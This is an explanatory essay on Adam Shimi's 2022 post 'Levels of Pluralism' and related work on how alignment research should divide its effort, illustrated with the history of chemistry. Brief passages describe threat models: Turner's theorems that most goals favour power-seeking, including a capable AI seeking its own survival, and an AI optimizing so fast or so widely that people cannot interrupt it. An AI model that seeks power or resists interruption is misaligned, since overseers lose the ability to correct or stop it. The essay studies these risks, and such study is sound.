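# Adam Shimi's "Levels of Pluralism" and the diversity of approaches in alignment research

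## Why did Adam Shimi think alignment research needs many approaches?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems far more capable than present ones. Adam Shimi's post "Levels of Pluralism" is about how a field like this one might divide its effort. He published it on 27 July 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field's early writing appeared, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for researchers. Shimi led the epistemology team at Conjecture, an alignment start-up founded that year. Epistemology is the study of how people come to know things, and he was interested in how alignment researchers produce knowledge and how they might do it faster.

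Shimi uses "pluralism" to mean pursuing several lines of research in parallel, not the view in AI ethics that there are many moral values. The post classifies pluralism into four levels, from a single researcher's methods up to the choice of problem, and ends with a rough test of when each is worth having. Shimi warned that the point was "not (yet)" to argue for pluralism, and his reasons for wanting more variety in alignment are mostly in other essays.

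Shimi was arguing against a view that comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is the body of theory, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Researchers spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles inside the paradigm, until they accumulate too many results that don't fit and a new paradigm replaces the old one. On this view, a mature science has one paradigm at a time. Shimi granted that few people hold the view so strictly, but he saw a milder preference everywhere for fewer options, ideally just one, on the grounds that there is only one correct answer. His reading in the history of science, especially outside physics, had persuaded him that parallel lines of research are much more common and more useful than Kuhn's view allows. Kuhn also described young sciences as contests between rival schools,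 and alignment in 2022 was a very young science, so their disagreement is about whether a field should hope to leave that stage.

### A disease that has not appeared yet

Shimi thought alignment was unusually hard to learn about. In an earlier essay, he explained why with a thought experiment about having to cure a disease that does not exist yet. Nobody has the disease, so you cannot collect data on it or test drugs. He suggested that alignment looks even worse, because the problem is new and the technology that would cause it does not exist yet either.

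Alignment disrupts the two methods that produce most knowledge. Scientists model something, predict what it will do and check the prediction. Engineers try the best solution they can think of, watch it fail, fix it and try again. Shimi did not think either method was useless in alignment, and he noted that an earlier draft had put the point too strongly. Researchers can still experiment on existing language models or on toy versions of the problem. But they then have to argue, rather than test, that the results carry over to the systems that matter, so they can no longer rely on the usual methods without much thought about why they work.

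So he looked for other ways of getting knowledge and found several in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently. One of his examples concerns the claim that many different goals would lead a capable AI to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources or its own survival. Alex Turner and colleagues had proved a version of this without testing an advanced AI. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, if you shuffle which states of the world a goal rewards, most of the resulting goals favour such power-seeking. Shimi compared this result with work on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimization problems, which is fast in practice although some inputs make it take exponentially long. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference by averaging the running time over small random changes to each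 input. They found that the slow inputs are so isolated that a slight change usually produces one the algorithm handles quickly. In Shimi's comparison, goals that do not encourage power-seeking are similarly isolated, but they are the ones we want to find.

This gives partial information about the shape of the space of goals. Shimi acknowledged that it does not show that every goal leads to power-seeking, or that people would pick goals at random from that space. Neither a laboratory scientist nor an engineer would try this method first. He concluded that no single method works as broadly in alignment as the usual ones do in other fields, so the field has to draw on every method it can find.

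### Six assumptions

Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, set out this worry as a list. Epistemological vigilance is the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind a method or model. The phrase goes back to the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, by way of the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron. Shimi's example is a researcher who asks children to sort their games into three categories that the researcher made up, then takes the sorting as proof that the categories are real.

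Writing about alignment, Shimi named six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing. In the table, "optimization" means the power to figure things out and change the world towards some result.

| Assumption | What it lets researchers take for granted | Why Shimi doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The problem has limits that one can estimate | Nobody knew a limit on a future AI's optimization, short of the laws of physics |
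| Direct access | One can experiment on the thing itself | AI systems of the relevant strength did not exist |
| Iteration | One can safely fail and try again | A single failure might be a catastrophe |
| Relaxed ergodicity | Averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later | Strong optimization makes improbable outcomes probable |
| Closedness | One can study the thing in isolation | A strong optimizer would exploit whatever the simplified model leaves out |
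| Newtonian reactions | A push on the system has a straightforward effect | The system may find another path to the same result |

The argument depends mostly on direct access and iteration. Someone who studies fluids or brains can observe them directly and gather a lot of data before forming any theory. Alignment researchers in 2022 couldn't, because the dangerous systems they worried about did not exist yet. Geologists and archaeologists can't observe the past directly either, so this alone would make alignment difficult but not strange. It also suggests an obvious remedy, which is to work on current systems and study the dangerous ones once they arrive.

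Waiting for direct access to a system works only if engineers can then test it, fix what breaks and test again. Shimi's example is the Apollo programme, where engines shook, seams evaporated and metal sheets warped in simulated space conditions. Engineers kept testing and fixing, and people came back from the Moon alive. But a strong enough AI with the wrong aims might leave no one able to fix it. If so, the first real trial could also be the last, so researchers have to work before they have the AI to study and accept the difficulties that brings. Shimi called this a "vicious synergy", because when one assumption fails, it removes the usual way of coping with the failure of another. Unboundedness makes this worse, since without a limit on the AI's power there is no limit on how bad a failed first try could be.

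Shimi acknowledged that each of the six assumptions also fails in some other field. Computer security, for example, has trouble with closedness, and preventing nuclear war may allow no second attempt. He claimed only that all six fail together in alignment. He let readers maintain that an assumption holds, as long as they argued for it. In an appendix, Conjecture took the firmer position that each assumption fails by default, and that researchers must either do without it or find a way to enforce it.

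Researchers in 2022 lacked direct access to what they wanted to study, but this problem weakens as AI systems grow stronger and become closer to the real object. The worry about iteration grows over the same period, because a failed trial does more damage when the system is more powerful. Neither of these central claims amounts to pluralism on its own, but they remove the easy way of settling on one approach, which is to run a decisive experiment. Backing a single favourite is riskier when that experiment may never be safe to run than when the field can run it next month.

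### Productive mistakes

Shimi made the positive case for variety in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a Conjecture essay he published on 9 April 2022. He began by admitting that he would not bet on any existing proposal for solving alignment, even though he thought the field was making progress. The rest of the essay explains how both can be true.

The title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Together they formulated the conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved on his way to Fermat's last theorem. Shimura tried to imitate his friend and found good mistakes hard to make. Shimi uses "productive mistake" to mean an idea that fails as a solution but reveals part of one. Copernicus's sun-centred system, for example, did not at first predict planetary positions as well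 as the older system did. Shimi also borrowed from the investor Paul Graham, who had noticed that almost every very successful start-up looked lame at the beginning. Graham advised people to stop looking for the flaw in such an idea and ask what large thing it might be the first version of.

Shimi then applied this to seven lines of alignment research, giving his doubts about each and then what he thought it had revealed. One was "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the Alignment Research Center's problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows when its ordinary outputs may not show it. Shimi disagreed with the Center's framing of the problem and with every proposed solution. But ELK had pushed people either to solve it or to explain why it was impossible or missed the point, and he counted that as progress. He also had doubts about Turner's theorems on power-seeking. He wondered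 whether they left out how an AI would use its power, and whether shuffled goals resemble the way real systems come to have goals. He could state those doubts so precisely only because Turner had expressed the idea mathematically.

Shimi argued that alignment research needs people who can uncover hidden evidence, an ability that goes along with cleverness but is not the same thing. Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré, who had worked on the same conflict between mechanics and electromagnetism, but Einstein saw what the known laws of physics already implied. Better mathematicians then developed his theory. Any one approach to a problem also tends to yield less as more people work on it. Alignment researchers liked to ask each other which of their colleagues they would want ten copies of. Shimi thought the question misleading because nobody is good at finding every relevant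 kind of evidence, so a varied group would do better than ten copies of its best member.

The argument depends on how quickly returns fall as more researchers take the same approach. Suppose the first researcher on the best approach finds eight useful things, the second four and the third two, while a weaker approach would give its first researcher three. Then the third researcher should take the weaker approach. If the best approach instead gives eight, seven and six, the third should join the other two, and having copies of the best researcher looks rather good. Shimi had no such figures for alignment, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had them in 2022. His cases from the history of science show that a mixed group has sometimes got further than one school would have, but not that it usually does.

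Shimi wanted variety within limits. He wrote that the researchers he praised all understood why alignment is hard: very strong optimization is dangerous, small errors in stating human values could matter a great deal, and an AI can be highly competent and still have bad goals. He was also writing about conceptual research, which formulates solutions and clarifies the main notions. He set experimental work aside in a footnote, while calling it crucial. Among people who expected powerful AI soon, he noted, many put most of their probability on 5 to 15 years, and he took this as a reason to make mistakes faster.

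### Replies from readers

The comments under the Conjecture essay were friendly, but some were rather damaging to its argument. One reader agreed that in worlds where things go well, people probably found a variety of approaches, but argued that pushing for variety doesn't necessarily make such a world more likely. The reader borrowed the "do" notation of causal inference, which distinguishes observing something from bringing it about. In the good case, variety results from many people thinking about the problem in a principled way. People who aim at variety directly may drop the principled thinking too early and end up with a heap of wacky ideas, which the reader admitted to having done at times. The same comment supported places that help people start on new approaches, because joining an existing line of work was much easier. The disagreement is therefore about what individual researchers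 should aim at and has little to do with what the field should fund.

The comment also raised a natural objection to all stories about brilliant ideas that once looked like garbage, which is that many bad ideas looked like garbage too. Histories of science record the successes. To use Shimi's advice, one would need to know what the good ideas had in common at the time, or what sort of process produced them. Graham's question about start-ups does not help much with this, since an investor can back a hundred companies and make enough money from one.

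Another comment objected to the historical analogy itself. In much of the history Shimi drew on, a strange idea ended up solving some important problem, and it didn't much matter which, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that solve alignment. The processes that work well when any discovery is welcome may be quite different from those that work on a fixed target. I think this is the most serious of the replies, and Shimi's own list of assumptions that alignment must do without strengthens it. Two of them are direct access and iteration, and chemists and astronomers had both, since they could observe the things they were arguing about and could be wrong for decades without doing much harm. His historical cases are therefore evidence about fields where researchers could eventually find out which mistakes had been productive. By July he had accepted at least part of the point. He wrote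 in "Levels of Pluralism" that alignment researchers have to solve the actual problem, and that spreading effort over several problems invites people to drift towards the easy ones.

Another reader asked whether the alignment problem has a solution at all. Mathematicians once hoped to give arithmetic a foundation that was both consistent and complete, but Kurt Gödel proved this impossible. Likewise, there is no general formula in radicals for equations of the fifth degree, and no distributed database can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network failures all at once. The reader argued that if everyone in a field assumes its problem is solvable, all their research leans the same way, so at least a few oddballs should try to prove the opposite. This was an argument for more pluralism than Shimi had proposed, and he seems to have taken it well. The reader, a colleague of his,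 reported that Shimi was open to impossibility arguments and had sent over a classic paper on such proofs in distributed computing. Two months later, Shimi added a footnote saying that if there were good reasons to think alignment impossible, the task would be to check them and then convince everyone to stop the race.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Sixteen days after the essay appeared, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo proposed a standard that is in tension with it. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) wrote that hard scientific problems are usually solved by compelling insights. He wanted anyone with an alignment proposal to be explicit about "where the hard work is done", meaning which part of the proposal is surprising or new enough to solve alignment even if it turns out to be very difficult.

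Shimi replied in the comments that he liked having an explicit rule drawn from the history of science but thought this one too strict. He predicted that the history of any great solution, traced back far enough, includes a crucial step that did not look like a compelling insight at the time. He accused Ngo of a double standard for judging Darwin and Einstein by their finished theories but Alan Turing by his work before it had produced a significant result. He also cited Galileo, who, on Paul Feyerabend's reading, changed the meanings of "rest" and "motion" to fit a moving Earth. To people at the time, this may have looked more like changing the rules than like an insight. Shimi called his prediction empirical and asked for counterexamples. Nobody in the thread offered a historical one, which is only weak evidence that he was right.

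Ngo partly conceded, saying that he was a fan of productive mistakes and would think about how to rephrase. He objected to confusing the claim that a researcher has an insight which might be big enough to solve alignment with the claim that they have very little grip on the problem and this direction is the best they have. He would be pretty happy if his post only made people admit that they had meant the second. He was concerned about newcomers, who tend to put established researchers on a pedestal and can lose a lot of time working out what a proposal is based on. This had happened to him with another researcher's posts on myopia, the idea of building AI systems that care only about the near term.

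Shimi accepted this version. He wrote that he too was suspicious of people who claimed to have found a path to alignment, and he strongly agreed that researchers should state their assumptions and the standing of their ideas. The two still disagreed about the history. Ngo maintained that his comparison was fair because the big insights of Darwin and Einstein came months or years before the mature theories (decades, for Darwin). Shimi answered that an insight looks clean and powerful once the theory around it is complete, which is poor evidence of how it looked when it was new. A third commenter, carboniferous_umbraculum, thought the two positions were compatible. On this view, people should expect a compelling explanation when somebody claims a breakthrough, and be sceptical if there is none, but demanding one may be a bad way to choose what to work on.

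The engineer Eric Drexler objected to Ngo on different grounds. He argued that alignment is an attempt to make something, and that engineers usually succeed by improving many components and fitting them together. No single insight solved the hard problem of spaceflight, so it would be a mistake to ask which part did. This is also a reason to want many lines of work, but it differs from Shimi's. Drexler's argument treats the contributions as parts of one machine, while Shimi had pictured rival attempts at an answer. Spaceflight is an awkward example for alignment, though, because alignment may not allow the same trial and error. Six weeks later, Shimi used the Apollo programme to show what engineers can do when they are free to break things and try again.

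## What are the four levels, and what does the history of science show about each?

Drexler and Shimi both wanted many lines of work, but they had different kinds of variety in mind. In "Levels of Pluralism", Shimi tried to distinguish these kinds by dividing research into four levels, according to what researchers share and what they do differently. The last column of this table applies the levels to a made-up country that wants fewer people to die of heart disease.

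| Level | What stays fixed | What varies | In heart disease research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The problem, its concrete form and the approach | The methods, ideas and analogies that one researcher or tradition uses | A group developing one drug uses animal studies, patient records and computer models |
| Approach | The problem and its concrete form | The approach | Everyone tries to lower blood pressure, some with drugs and some with diet |
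| Operationalization | The problem | The concrete form that people give it | Some groups try to lower blood pressure and others cholesterol |
| Problem | Only the broad aim | The problem itself | Some groups study diabetes instead, hoping that the results will help |

The word "operationalization" goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wanted every physical concept to come with a definite way of measuring it. Shimi uses it more broadly, for all the choices that turn a general problem into one people can work on.

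Shimi left psychological and financial limits out of the scheme, such as how many approaches a researcher can keep in mind and whether a field can afford them all. He wanted to find the ideal strategy before dealing with these obstacles. He admitted that this fit poorly with his own advice to question hidden assumptions, since the human factors might matter too much to leave out.

### One tradition, many methods

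Shimi's example of individual pluralism comes from the philosopher Adrian Currie, who calls geologists, archaeologists and other historical scientists "methodological omnivores", meaning that they use whatever tools suit the case and adapt them to it. In one of Currie's examples, archaeologists in 2004 discovered a burial at the Maya city of Tikal containing the partly burned remains of two males. Mazariegos and colleagues (2015) concluded that sometime in the fifth century people had dug a pit, filled it with fuel and thrown the two in, either already dead or still alive.

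They needed six kinds of evidence for this. Damage to the bones indicated how the two had died, and isotopes in the remains indicated where they had come from. To connect the deaths to Maya ritual, the researchers used colonial missionaries' reports, oral narratives, surviving images and the architecture of Maya ruins. Each kind is weak alone. Bones do not reveal what a ceremony meant, and the missionaries wrote about a thousand years after the deaths.

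Shimi contrasted this with Albert Einstein and Ludwig Boltzmann, who got very far with a small set of methods. He thought they could because they already had strong principles to guide them. Einstein knew what a field theory should look like and rejected forces that act instantly at a distance, while Boltzmann had the mathematical building blocks of statistical mechanics. The archaeologists had no such guide, and their evidence fitted many explanations. Einstein is a slightly awkward example because he described himself as an opportunist about method, though Shimi believed he was more focused in practice. Shimi also pointed out that the two physicists' success shows only that they could manage without more methods, not that more methods would have been useless to them.

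### Several approaches to one question

In approach pluralism, separate groups independently try to answer a question that they all understand in the same way. This is probably what most people picture when they hear the word "pluralism". Shimi's example, about electrolysis, comes from *Is Water H2O?* (2012) by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. In electrolysis, an electric current passes through a liquid and causes chemical reactions.

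In 1800, soon after Alessandro Volta invented the battery, experimenters in London ran a current through water and obtained hydrogen and oxygen. This looked like proof that water is a compound of the two, as Antoine Lavoisier had argued. But oxygen always appeared at the wire from the battery's positive pole and hydrogen at the other wire, which could be several inches away. If the current was breaking up single particles of water, both gases should have come out at the same place. Chang calls this the distance problem.

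Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded that the current was not breaking up anything. He took water to be an element. Positive electricity turned it into oxygen, he thought, and negative electricity turned it into hydrogen. Each gas then forms where its kind of electricity enters, and the problem disappears. Chemists who held that water is a compound had to work harder:

- Gaspard Monge proposed that each wire drew one ingredient out of the water around it and left an excess of the other.
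- Some thought that electricity seized one part of a water particle, carried it invisibly to the other wire and let it go there.
- Theodor Grotthuss imagined a chain of water molecules between the wires, lined up like little magnets. The negative wire takes the hydrogen from the nearest molecule, the abandoned oxygen takes hydrogen from the next molecule, and so on until there is oxygen to spare at the far end.

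None of these convinced everyone. Chang's chapter *Electrolysis* (2012) describes how chemists studied electrochemistry for nearly a century without agreeing on some very basic questions. They still standardized their experiments, and several competing theoretical systems each contributed something. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that water contains separate charged particles, called ions, even before anyone switches on the current. The negative wire collects one sort and the positive wire the other, so no single molecule has to be in two places.

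Chang argues that Arrhenius needed three earlier systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius supplied the idea of charged ions, Michael Faraday made chemists less reliant on explanations based on electrostatic attraction, and Rudolf Clausius supplied the idea that moving molecules sometimes split spontaneously. If one system had had a monopoly, Chang writes, the breakthrough would have been impossible, at least in that form and by that path. That qualification weakens the claim considerably, because almost any change to the history would have altered the path. The important question for Shimi is whether chemists under a monopoly would have reached the answer later or not at all.

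The tolerance also had limits, since mainstream chemists shut Ritter out without refuting him, as Chang (2012) acknowledges in *Water*. Chang regrets this, but the field still progressed, so the episode could equally suggest that a field can drop some approaches without much harm. Chang also recounts that when Arrhenius took his new theory to his professor, Per Cleve, Cleve called it very interesting and said goodbye. Cleve later explained that he had not expected the theory to last because new theories appeared all the time and almost all of them were wrong. That was a reasonable expectation for new theories in general. It also supports the reader who told Shimi that many bad ideas had looked like garbage too, since Cleve had no obvious way to tell this theory from the others.

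The same science can look uniform or varied depending on the level. Shimi used Newtonian mechanics as an example of success with a single approach, which took physicists from the principles in Newton's *Principia* to rockets in space. But he also used classical mechanics as an example of variety at the next level, because physicists have three formulations of it (Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian) and each works best on different problems.

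### Several ways to make a problem concrete

Shimi considered operationalization the easiest level to overlook. Once researchers settle on a concrete version of a problem, they tend to forget that they chose it, even though it may contain strong assumptions. If they pursue several versions at once, the disagreements reveal those assumptions.

His main example is how chemists worked out the formula of water. In 1808 John Dalton proposed that each element has its own kind of atom, with its own weight, and that atoms join in simple ratios to form compounds. Chemists could not weigh an atom, but they could weigh the ingredients of a compound. In modern figures, 1 gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen to make water, and with 16 grams to make hydrogen peroxide. If an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, then water has one atom of each (HO, or 1:8) and peroxide has a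 second oxygen atom (HO2, or 1:16). If it weighs 16 times as much, the same measurements fit H2O for water (2:16, or 1:8) and H2O2 for peroxide (2:32, or 1:16).

| Assumed weight of an oxygen atom (hydrogen = 1) | Water | Hydrogen peroxide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | HO2 | HO4 |
| 8 | HO | HO2 |
| 16 | H2O | H2O2 |
| 32 | H4O | H4O2 |

The table could be extended indefinitely. Chang's chapter *HO or H2O?* (2012) shows that halving the atomic weight of any element and doubling the number of its atoms in every formula produces another consistent system. Chemists needed the atomic weights to work out the formulas, and vice versa.

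Dalton tried to break the circle with a rule of simplicity. Water was the only compound of hydrogen and oxygen he knew, so he gave it the simplest formula, HO. When two elements formed two compounds, his rule gave one compound two atoms and the other three. Alan Chalmers, in *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*, points out that this did not settle which of the two common oxides of carbon had two atoms. The rule is equally ambiguous for water and hydrogen peroxide. If water is the two-atom compound, oxygen has an atomic weight of 8. If peroxide is HO and water is H2O, oxygen has an atomic weight of 16.

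Chemists used rival systems of weights and formulas for decades. Leopold Gmelin gave oxygen a weight of 8 and wrote water as HO. In 1826 Berzelius gave oxygen a weight of 16 and wrote water as H2O, but he also gave silver a weight of 216, twice both Gmelin's figure and the modern one. Chang sorts the chemists into five groups by how they connected the idea of an atom to laboratory work. The first kept strictly to combining weights, the second used electrolysis and explained reactions by electrical attraction, and the third also used the volumes of gases. The fourth studied which parts of a molecule chemists could replace, and the fifth studied how its atoms were arranged in space.

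The volume method shows why no single system won quickly. Two volumes of hydrogen always combine with one volume of oxygen. If equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles, as Amedeo Avogadro assumed, the formula should be H2O. But the reaction produces two volumes of water vapour, not the one volume that this reasoning predicts. Avogadro saved his assumption by proposing that the particles of hydrogen and oxygen gas are pairs of atoms, H2 and O2, which split up during the reaction. Most chemists found this arbitrary. They asked why identical atoms should stick together at all, especially if atoms of one element all carry the same charge and should repel each other, and why they should form pairs rather than groups of three.

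A different way of counting atoms came from organic chemistry. Alexander Williamson described alcohol as water with an ethyl group (a cluster of carbon and hydrogen atoms) in place of one hydrogen atom, and ether as water with ethyl groups in place of both. If chemists can replace water's hydrogen in two separate steps, water must contain at least two hydrogen atoms. Chemists developed the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, from such replacements. The resulting formulas agreed with those from gas volumes, and by the 1860s most chemists accepted H2O.

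Historians disagree about which evidence mattered most. Chang thinks it was counting by substitution, more than Stanislao Cannizzaro's well-known revival of Avogadro's idea. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, gives a central place to Cannizzaro's 1858 synthesis. In Norton's account, chemists broke the circle with three hypotheses that supported one another: Avogadro's, a law relating atomic weight to the heat needed to warm an element, and a law relating similar crystals to similar formulas. With the heat law, even a rough measurement can show whether silver's atomic weight is 108 or 216. Norton stresses that none of the three hypotheses was decisive alone.

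In both accounts chemists needed several independent kinds of evidence, but the two accounts support different levels of pluralism. Chang describes schools with different practices, whose work eventually fitted together. In Norton's account, one person, Cannizzaro, gathered every kind of evidence he could find, much as the archaeologists at Tikal did, although other people had produced most of it. Chalmers complicates the example further by arguing that chemists could use formulas without believing in atoms, reading H2O as two standard portions of hydrogen to one of oxygen. They still had to choose between HO and H2O, but for some of them the choice was not about how to make atoms concrete.

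Shimi's contrasting case is comparative linguistics, which reconstructs lost parent languages such as Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European languages and many in South Asia. Its practitioners all treat systematic similarities as signs of common descent and explain most differences by changes in sound. With this one framework they have made very specific predictions, some of which later evidence confirmed. Shimi said he was still reading about the field. He was amused that the assumption of common descent, which proved productive, apparently came from a mistaken biblical account of how languages spread.

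### One abstract problem, many concrete versions

In Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), published two days after "Levels of Pluralism", Shimi tried to give alignment researchers a basis for this sort of variety. He thought the difficulty was to state the problem abstractly enough to allow many concrete versions without losing what makes it hard. His candidate was "unbounded atomic optimization". Optimization again means pushing the world towards some result, and it is unbounded if it is finite but has no known limit. In distributed computing, an operation is "atomic" if other processes cannot observe it half-finished. Shimi uses the word for optimization that people cannot in practice interrupt.

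An AI might be impossible to interrupt because it thinks and acts much faster than people, or because it is slow but spread through the whole economy, so that stopping it would take a worldwide agreement that nobody can reach. Shimi wanted a description that covered both cases because he kept meeting people who dismissed the danger after finding one scenario implausible.

He proposed three ways to turn the abstraction into something researchers can work on. The obvious one is to make it concrete by assuming what kind of system will do the optimizing. "Prosaic alignment" assumes neural networks trained by present methods, while Steve Byrnes assumes algorithms like those of the human neocortex. Such assumptions give researchers more to work with, but the concrete version may be much easier than the real problem, or a different problem.

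Researchers can instead stay at the abstract level and choose an intervention. John Wentworth looks for exact definitions of human values, so that an AI would not have to pursue a rough substitute. Stuart Armstrong studies how to extend values when an AI's basic concepts change. This work resembles fundamental science, and it can be hard to tell what the results imply for a solution. The last approach is to start from a method and put the problem in a form that suits it, as Vanessa Kosoy does with the mathematical theory of learning. The method may have little to do with alignment, or it may turn alignment into another field's hardest unsolved problem. The categories overlap, and Byrnes appears in two because he also starts from neuroscience.

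Shimi admitted that the abstraction assumes alignment is hard. If AI systems gain power slowly enough for people to adapt between one and the next, the process is not atomic. He thought this hope looked more like wishful thinking than argument. But every version derived from his statement makes the same assumption, so the resulting variety excludes the views of people who reject it. The chemists, by contrast, did not derive their five systems from an agreed statement of the problem, and they disagreed about the goals of chemistry.

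### Several problems

Shimi trusted problem pluralism least because he feared it would let alignment research drift towards easy problems. He did not object to it in fields where the goal is knowledge in general. He could imagine cases where it helps but had trouble finding one in the history of science or technology.

His own chemistry example may contain one. The chemists who studied substitution mostly wanted to classify organic compounds, and some denied that their diagrams showed real molecules. Those who used combining weights wanted to analyse substances, while those who relied on electrolysis wanted to explain reactions. Chang stresses that these systems had different aims, and says that some of the decisive clues came from subtle work in organic chemistry in the 1840s and 1850s. If the problem was to find the formula of water, many of the people who helped to solve it were working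 on something else. Describing the problem more broadly, as understanding how matter combines, avoids this conclusion, but then almost any chemist was working on it. The boundary between the two upper levels depends on how broadly one defines the problem, and Shimi gave no rule for that.

### What historians made of Chang's case

Joachim Schummer (2013), the editor of a journal on the philosophy of chemistry, found Chang largely convincing but thought he exaggerated how cleanly the five systems were divided. Chang himself had called the systems "contemporary fictions". If individual chemists moved freely between weights, volumes and substitutions, their success in Shimi's example is partly evidence for individual pluralism.

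In *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015), Martin Kusch disputes a part of the book that Shimi did not use. Chang argues there that chemists gave up phlogiston, a supposed ingredient of everything that burns, too early when they adopted Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Kusch replies that they had overwhelmingly good reasons to switch, including reasons to trust other people's experiments, and that the ideas about phlogiston never formed a single system. Richard Kirwan, who had one of the best-developed versions, gave it up in 1791 because he knew of no clear experiment that supported a central claim. If Kusch is right, chemistry settled on one theory at about the right time. His criticism does not affect the cases of electrolysis and atomic weights, but Chang said he became a pluralist because he could not convince himself that the phlogiston theory was simply wrong.

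Chang suggests that chemists might have discovered the electron sooner if they had kept phlogiston. In *The Tory Interpretation of History*, the historian Michael Gordin (2014) answers that we can judge this and similar claims only by today's science, which grew out of the choices that chemists actually made. He adds that Chang doesn't say what they would have neglected in the meantime. We cannot know whether the concept of entropy would have come later, for example, or whether anyone would have developed spectral analysis.

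Shimi's examples have the same weakness. He says that Einstein's success with few methods does not show that more would have been useless. By the same reasoning, Arrhenius's success in a field with many theories does not show that a field with one would have failed. The examples show that both patterns can work, but not how often, because Shimi matched each success with another success. A fairer test would also include fields where many schools competed for decades and made no progress, and would compare fields that faced similar problems with similar resources.

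Progress in chemistry was also slow. After Dalton proposed his atomic theory, chemists took about half a century to reach general agreement that water is H2O, and electrochemists worked for more than eighty years without Arrhenius's theory. Many of the people Shimi was writing for expected to have far less time.

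## How can a field tell when several lines of research are better than one?

A field with little time cannot pursue every idea to see which ones work. At the end of "Levels of Pluralism", Shimi proposed a rough test, based on a geometric picture of research, for when variety is worth having at each of his four levels.

### Evidence in a space

In this picture, a problem is a space with far more than three dimensions. It contains what Shimi calls bits of evidence, pieces of information that help solve the problem. Some bits lie in clusters, or veins, like ore in a mine, and researchers who find a rich vein can extract evidence from it for a long time. Other bits are scattered, and researchers have to collect them one at a time with whatever tools they have.

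In the model, operationalizations are simplified views that drop some dimensions and emphasize others. People use them because they are bad at high-dimensional geometry. The views can differ as much as the shadows of a bent wire, which can look like a tangle from one side and a face from another. Depending on how good an operationalization is, it can make evidence easier to find or hide it.

| Level | When Shimi thinks variety is worth having |
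|---|---|
| Individual | The available veins are poor, and the evidence is scattered |
| Approach | There are several rich veins, or there are areas of scattered evidence |
| Operationalization | Several views of the space are reasonably productive, even if one is much better than the rest |
| Problem | Another space contains evidence related to the evidence in the original one |

Shimi's tentative answer was that variety helps most at the levels of approach and operationalization. He thought many problems have some especially productive directions, so a single researcher can often do well with few methods. Changing the problem means moving to a different space, which seemed to him a distraction unless the two spaces are strongly connected.

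Shimi's historical examples fit his model well, but he built the model from them, so they can't also test it. In these examples, Einstein had a rich vein of evidence, while the archaeologists at Tikal had scattered evidence.

### Weaknesses of the model

All four conditions depend on where the evidence lies, and researchers can learn this only by searching. Suppose they try many methods for ten years and get a little from each. Their results would look the same whether the evidence is really scattered or there is a rich source that nobody has found yet.

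Shimi also gave no way to count bits of evidence or decide how rich a vein has to be. In *Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment*, a follow-up from later in 2022, he offered the intuition that the evidence in alignment is dispersed, so no single trick is enough. This may be right, but a young field could give the same impression if it had one vein that nobody had found yet.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg uses a similar picture for computer simulations, described on his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. In his "epistemic landscape", each point is a research approach with a certain payoff, and scientists learn the shape of the landscape by exploring it. Someone who runs such a simulation can compare ways of searching because they designed the landscape, but a real field has no known landscape to check against.

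The conditions also don't rule out overlap. Two rich veins might contain much the same information, so mining both would add little. Shimi described approach pluralism as taking "decorrelated stabs at the same problem", meaning attempts that don't tend to succeed or fail together. That is the right idea, but he did not include it in the test.

Shimi said the next step was to make the criteria precise enough to apply to a field like alignment, which he called a massive task. In *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, he wrote that the field still lacked good descriptions of which research strategies work in which circumstances, and that he wanted to provide them at Conjecture. He doesn't seem to have produced a usable test for pluralism.

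Two months after the post on levels, Shimi (2022) set out a different agenda in *Methodological Therapy*. His team had asked alignment researchers what slowed them down. The most common answer was running experiments, followed by formalizing intuitions, fitting separate insights together and proving theorems. Shimi replied that scientists have managed without each of these. Michael Faraday, for example, worked out the main principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics. The team wanted to help researchers notice "cached methodologies", research habits that they no longer recognize as choices. This could give individual researchers more methods, but it would not help a field work out where to find evidence.

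Shimi later turned to "epistemic regularities", features of the world that spare people impossible calculations. In most of physics, for example, an experiment does not change the law under study, whereas an economic policy can change the economy. A method that relies on this regularity may fail when economists borrow it. Researchers can sometimes check for a regularity before they start, so regularities are a more practical guide than the location of undiscovered evidence. But in *My Model of Epistemology* Shimi wrote that a detailed, classified list of regularities was the biggest missing piece, and that he had tried to write one a handful of times and usually given up. In *A Methodologist's Apology* he described himself as "far from a full theory". Even a complete list would mainly help people match methods to problems, and they would still have to decide how many methods to pursue at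 once.

### Ten researchers and two methods

Philosophers of science had been studying that decision mathematically for decades, but Shimi's post did not use their work. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a community of chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found it. Each chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few had built models.

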